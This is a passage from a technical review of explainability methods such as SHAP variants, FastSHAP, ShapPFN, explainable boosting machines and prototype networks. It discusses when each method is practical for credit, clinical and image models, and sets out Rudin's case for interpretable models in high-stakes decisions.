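SHAP-style methods for text also differ in what they explain. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* describes TokenSHAP, which removes tokens from the prompt and measures how similar the new response is to the original. A token whose removal changes only one word of the response can get a low score, even if that word is "not". *TokenShapley* (2025) instead looks for the parts of a source text that support an answer. It improved accuracy by 11% to 23% on two benchmarks, but these measure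 whether the method finds the right evidence, and a model could have ignored that evidence and answered from memory.

Gao and colleagues argue that post hoc methods always leave a gap between the explanation and the model's computation, because they approximate it from outside. Such explanations can still be informative, since LIME and SHAP both beat random scores in the word-removal test described earlier. A language model's own account of its reasoning may be a worse guide to its computation. Barbiero and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5 explain its answers step by step, then measured the share of the answers' sensitivity to the input that this reasoning did not explain. The share was consistently above 0.8, where 1 would mean that the reasoning explained none of the sensitivity.

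The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues track all concern concepts, so they don't show whether Steerling-8B's word scores are better than those of LIME or SHAP. Researchers could test this by running all three methods on Steerling-8B, masking the words each method ranks highest, and comparing the drops in probability. Because the model was trained on masked text, the test would avoid the usual problem of unfamiliar inputs.

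## When is each approach practical?

Guide Labs could build concepts into Steerling-8B because it trained the model itself. A bank that buys a finished credit model can't do this, but a hospital that designs its own risk model may not need LIME or SHAP.

### Models that already exist

Suppose a bank can use a purchased credit model only by sending in an application and receiving a score. The bank can run LIME and KernelSHAP, which need only the model's outputs, but it can't run Integrated Gradients, which needs the model's gradients, or add a penalty to the training loss. At 100 predictions per second, the 210,800 predictions KernelSHAP needed in the earlier thirty-feature example would take 35 minutes per applicant. If the applicant only wants to know whether any of five specific changes would win approval, five predictions are enough.

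Rounding can also distort LIME's explanations. If the seller rounds scores to whole points, a slightly higher income may leave the score unchanged, and LIME with very little noise would then return a coefficient of zero for income. The bank should add enough noise to move the score by several points.

The seller may also replace the model without telling the bank, so the bank's stored explanations would describe the old model. The bank can check for this by resending a fixed set of test applications every week, and recompute its explanations if any score changes. This check would miss changes that don't affect the test applications' scores.

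SHAP is practical for a lender that already uses a collection of decision trees, because TreeSHAP quickly computes exact SHAP values for trees. Using SENN or ExpO would require replacing the model, because both train by following gradients, and a tree's output is flat between splits, so its gradient there is zero. With TreeSHAP, the lender mainly has to choose the background data, which is the group each applicant is compared with. It can use past applicants in general to explain why a score is below average, or only approved applicants to explain why it is below the scores of people who got loans.

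After a model update, analysts should rerun TreeSHAP with the old background data before switching to new data. Otherwise they can't tell whether a score changed because of the model or the background data.

### Training a network to output SHAP values

A company that explains thousands of predictions a day can do most of the computation in advance. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to estimate an input's SHAP values in one pass, leaving the original model unchanged.

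Training doesn't require correct SHAP values to copy. At each step, it picks a random input x and a random subset S of the features, with probabilities proportional to KernelSHAP's weights, and minimises

( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) )²

where v(∅) is the output with every feature absent and the sum runs over the features in S. KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for each prediction, while FastSHAP trains one network to solve it for all inputs.

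The network's raw scores may not add up to the required total, so FastSHAP can divide the difference equally among the features. For the rectangle with sides (2, 3) and reference (0, 0), suppose the network returns (2.5, 2.9). These scores add up to 5.4 instead of 6, so the correction adds 0.3 to each, giving (2.8, 3.2). The squared distance from the true values (3, 3) falls from 0.26 to 0.08. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction brings the estimates closer to the true SHAP values.

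On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per prediction to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass, while the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. Sampling with more runs than that gives more accurate values than FastSHAP, because FastSHAP's error doesn't shrink after training.

FastSHAP took 146 minutes to train on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. It then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, compared with 1,090 minutes for KernelSHAP, so FastSHAP took less time overall, including training, beyond about 134 images. On CIFAR-10, that threshold was about 1,530 images because training took longer and KernelSHAP was faster. Grad-CAM needs no training and explained 1,000 Imagenette images in 0.3 minutes. It was also about as good as FastSHAP at finding the regions whose removal reduced accuracy, so someone who only wants to locate important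 regions may not need FastSHAP.

Training an explainer is harder for large pretrained networks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes using FastSHAP with the language model BERT. The explainer and the model it explains both had to fit in GPU memory, which limited training to one text at a time and 32 subsets per text. Training was unstable and took three days on a single A100. The paper argues that 32 subsets make FastSHAP no better than KernelSHAP with 32 samples. That seems too pessimistic, because the true SHAP values minimise FastSHAP's loss regardless of how many subsets each step uses, although using fewer makes training noisier.

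If developers update a model but not its FastSHAP explainer, the explainer's scores will still reflect how the old model used each feature. FastSHAP's correction makes the scores add up to the new model's output anyway, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake. Developers need to compare some of the scores with KernelSHAP values computed for the new model, and probably need to retrain the explainer after every substantial update.

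### Putting the SHAP loss inside the model

A model avoids this problem if it predicts by adding up its own estimated SHAP values. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) introduces such a design, ViaSHAP. Its scores matched reference SHAP values more closely on some datasets than on others. In one version, R², which equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.999 on the Abalone dataset but 0.677 on Helena.

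*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) extends the idea to a tabular foundation model. This kind of network trains on a huge number of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. The model, ShapPFN, reads the new table's labelled rows and returns a baseline and one score per feature for each unlabelled row. Across 14 datasets with few features, its scores matched KernelSHAP's with an R² of 0.963. ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds on average to explain 50 rows, and KernelSHAP took 610 seconds.

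The same architecture without the SHAP loss had an R² of only 0.179, although its scores also added up to the output exactly. This is more evidence that an additive form doesn't determine what the scores mean. The SHAP loss didn't reduce accuracy at the chosen weight. ShapPFN's average AUC was 0.848, the same as a similar network without the additive form. In the tuning experiments, raising the weight of the loss from 1 to 50 reduced AUC from 0.829 to 0.777 and also made the scores worse.

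When the data change, a ShapPFN user can supply the new table and get new predictions and explanations without further training. But the scores are still SHAP values, so they have the same limitations for predicting the effect of changing a feature.

### A new clinical risk model

A team designing a risk model for tabular data can choose the model's form before training. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on identifying people who had ever had a heart attack, using data from 442,067 people in a US health survey. One was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one curve per feature, like a neural additive model, but builds the curves from small decision trees. It also adds terms for selected pairs of features.

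The best model, a tabular foundation model called TabICL, had an AUC of 0.8440, compared with 0.8430 for EBM and 0.8405 for logistic regression. EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

These figures exclude two features that Bin Tareaf and colleagues consider consequences of a diagnosis: a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. Including them raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, fifty times the gap between EBM and TabICL, so the choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model.

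The researchers also used EBM's known importance scores to test post hoc explainers. When they applied KernelSHAP to EBM, its feature ranking had a Kendall correlation with EBM's own of 0.72 after 25 samples and 0.87 after 500, while LIME's correlation stayed near 0.63. The paper reports that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten most important features, but LIME's overlap score of 0.45 means that about six of the ten were right. KernelSHAP's ranking may also differ from EBM's because the two methods treat pairs of features differently, so the gap may not be entirely error.

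A built-in explanation can make a model easier to repair. With one threshold for everyone, EBM detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. The researchers reduced the average gap from 12.8 to 1.0 percentage points by editing the terms that involve sex and adjusting the starting value for each sex. Separate thresholds for men and women, which work with any model, reduced it to 1.3 points. Editing was therefore useful mostly because other people could inspect the changes.

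The models worked almost as well on the next year's survey, losing at most 0.0016 in AUC without retraining. When the researchers retrained EBM on the new data, its curves stayed within the uncertainty bands of the old ones. A hospital can't count on the curves staying this stable after every update. Retraining would also erase manual edits, so the hospital would need to record them, reapply them and check that they still work.

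### Image classifiers and fine-tuned networks

The owner of an image classifier can keep it unchanged and explain its predictions with Grad-CAM or FastSHAP, or convert it to a B-cos network. Conversion requires the weights, training data and enough computing power for further training. The owner also has to retest the classifier after conversion, because its predictions change.

Prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with learned examples, also need checks because several prototypes for one class can end up responding to the same region. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*. A bird classifier might have ten prototypes that all match the head, so its explanation would seem to offer ten pieces of evidence when there is only one. Developers often add a penalty for similar prototypes, but Jia and colleagues argue that the classification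 loss can overpower it. They instead require the prototypes for each class to be at right angles to one another in the network's internal representation. Such prototypes can still match the same part of an image, so the method also penalizes overlapping regions.

A company that fine-tunes a pretrained language model has the weights but usually can't afford to repeat the original training. It can use LIME or SHAP, and it can make word-removal tests more valid by including masked text in the fine-tuning data. It could also make the final prediction pass through labelled concepts, but it would have to collect the labels. Further fine-tuning can change what the concepts represent even if their names stay the same, so the company has to retest the concepts as well as the accuracy after each round.

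### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

US courts use COMPAS, the commercial risk score behind one of the datasets in the SENN experiments, in bail and parole decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses it as a main example in arguing against black boxes with separate explanations. The argument has five premises:

- Complicated models aren't necessarily more accurate.
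- A separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and could replace it.
- Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to make sense.
- People can't easily combine a black box's score with facts that the model doesn't consider.
- A complicated model with an added explainer gives people more opportunities to make mistakes.

Rudin's example of an unfaithful explanation is a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may not use race, and its scores may correlate with race only through age and criminal history. A model that closely imitates another model's outputs can therefore rely on different features.

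A separate explanation can be correct without reproducing the whole model, so Rudin's claim that every such explanation must be wrong is too strong. The gradient of a ReLU network describes the network perfectly within a linear region, even though it doesn't reproduce the network elsewhere. TreeSHAP's values are also exact, but they answer a narrower question than how the whole model works. Rudin makes a stronger argument that if a tenth of explanations are wrong and users can't tell which, they can't trust any of them.

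Image explanations often leave out too much. Rudin shows two maps of the regions a network used in a photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps are almost identical, so neither explains why the network preferred one label. Signed contributions for each class, such as those from a B-cos network, can at least show whether a region counts for or against a label.

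As an example of a fact outside the model, Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. Publishing the list of features would inform them without a new model. Deciding how much a missing fact should change the risk is harder. Rudin presents a simple alternative with five yes-or-no questions, each worth 1 or −1 points. A score of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and a score of 2 means 73.1%. A judge who considers an additional fact as serious as one of the questions can see roughly how much it should change the risk.

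COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If people enter each one incorrectly 1% of the time, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. A built-in explanation doesn't prevent these errors if the model still uses 130 features.

COMPAS is an imperfect example for neural networks because it is a black box due to its owner's secrecy, and Rudin acknowledges that it would probably be interpretable if published. Her argument also supports rule lists, scoring systems and additive models more than SENN, whose coefficients come from a complicated network.

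*No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and argues that even models people call interpretable need explanations. For example, Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that EBM's plots for pairs of features are so irregular in practice that specialists can't meaningfully interpret them or compare them with what they know. Koike restricts each plot to a simple bell-shaped surface, and the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets.

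Another reply, in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, is that interpretable models can't adequately handle many real problems. The paper cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average health outcomes, even if it is opaque. Rudin could accept that principle and still deny that opaque models give better outcomes, so the dispute is partly about which models measurably do better.

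### Is accuracy lost?

Rudin limits the claim about accuracy mainly to tabular data with meaningful features. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1%, while interpretable results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions. The heart attack study supports the claim, but broader benchmarks are less favourable to it.

*TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark for tabular data that its maintainers keep updating. The following scores, from *TabAbax* (2026), cover 51 datasets and 99 methods. Elo is a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess:

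| Method | Type | Elo | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 94.6% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 91.6% |
| LightGBM | Decision trees | 1,411 | 61.6% |
| EBM | Additive, with pairs | 1,254 | 44.9% |
| Linear model | Linear | 988 | 19.3% |

By the usual Elo formula, LightGBM should beat EBM on about 71% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat EBM on 97%. Both conventional models are now far behind the leading models. LightGBM ranked third in a 2025 TabArena table but ranks 25th in this one, mostly behind newer foundation models.

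Elo counts wins but ignores their margins. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) measures the size of the performance gap on 40 datasets. A compact interpretable model came within 0.014 of the average AUC of the best tree ensembles, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts to inspect. The AUC difference means that, out of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the compact model ranks about 14 more wrongly. EBM did slightly better than the compact model but was much larger.

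Interpretable models are most likely to lose accuracy when features matter only in combination. For example, a disease might be likely only when exactly one of two biomarkers is high, so neither biomarker predicts it alone. EBM can miss such a pair because it chooses pairs after fitting the single-feature curves. Krishnamoorthy searches for pairs directly and beats the other methods on such data, but the compact model does worse when three or more features interact.

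Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Whether the ban applied would depend on how "equally well" was defined. In the heart attack study, the rule would ban TabICL if EBM's AUC only had to be within 0.005 of TabICL's, but not if it had to match exactly. A regulator would also need a definition of "interpretable", which *No silver bullet* says doesn't exist.

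Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, so that others could judge whether any difference in accuracy matters. This would go beyond European data protection rules, which she reads as requiring an explanation but not an interpretable model. She found it unclear whether that explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

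Suppose every applicant's credit limit is exactly half their income. One model adds 2 points per $1,000 of income and ignores the credit limit, while another adds 4 points per $1,000 of credit limit and ignores income. Both models give every applicant the same score, so no accuracy test on real applicants can distinguish them. But a lender using the first model would tell a refused applicant that their income was too low, while a lender using the second would say that their credit limit was too low.

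Both models are linear, so both explanations can be perfectly faithful, and building explanations into the models doesn't help. A penalty on the coefficients would select one answer. An L1 penalty favours the income model, with coefficients of 2 and 0, while an L2 penalty spreads the effect over both features, with coefficients of 1.6 and 0.8. All of these models fit the data equally well, so the choice comes from the penalty.

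In the heart attack study, EBM and a tree ensemble called XGBoost had the same AUC to four decimal places. EBM's own importance ranking and TreeSHAP's ranking for XGBoost put about 94% of feature pairs in the same order (a correlation of 0.884). The remaining disagreement can't all be due to the models, since KernelSHAP's ranking for EBM also differed from EBM's own. Developers can run a cleaner test by training several equally accurate models, explaining them all with the same method, and reporting which features change rank.

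### From the model to the world

Even when several models agree, their explanations can be wrong about what causes an outcome. An explainable boosting machine that includes previous angina could show exactly how much that diagnosis raises its estimate of heart attack risk. But the diagnosis may not have contributed to the heart attack, because doctors may have recorded it afterwards. The explanation would describe the model accurately but mislead a doctor who used it to look for causes.

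Oh and Jin accept that post hoc explanations can suggest how something might work when other evidence supports them, but not that they are enough to establish how it actually works. The same reasoning applies to built-in explanations, which also describe only the model.

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge can blur this distinction. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a network that detects faults in a simulated chemical plant. The methods mostly agreed but differed on four faults. For one, random variation in a feed's composition, Integrated Gradients ranked the reactor's cooling water temperature and valve highest, while SHAP ranked the compressor's power use and another cooling temperature highest. Gravanis and colleagues considered SHAP more informative because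 its top variables departed further from normal operation.

That shows which variables the fault disturbed most, but the network may have relied on others. An engineer looking for the fault might reasonably start with the variables SHAP identifies. To find out which explanation describes the network better, the engineer would have to change those variables in the network's input and see how its output responds. Finding the cause of the fault would require testing the plant.
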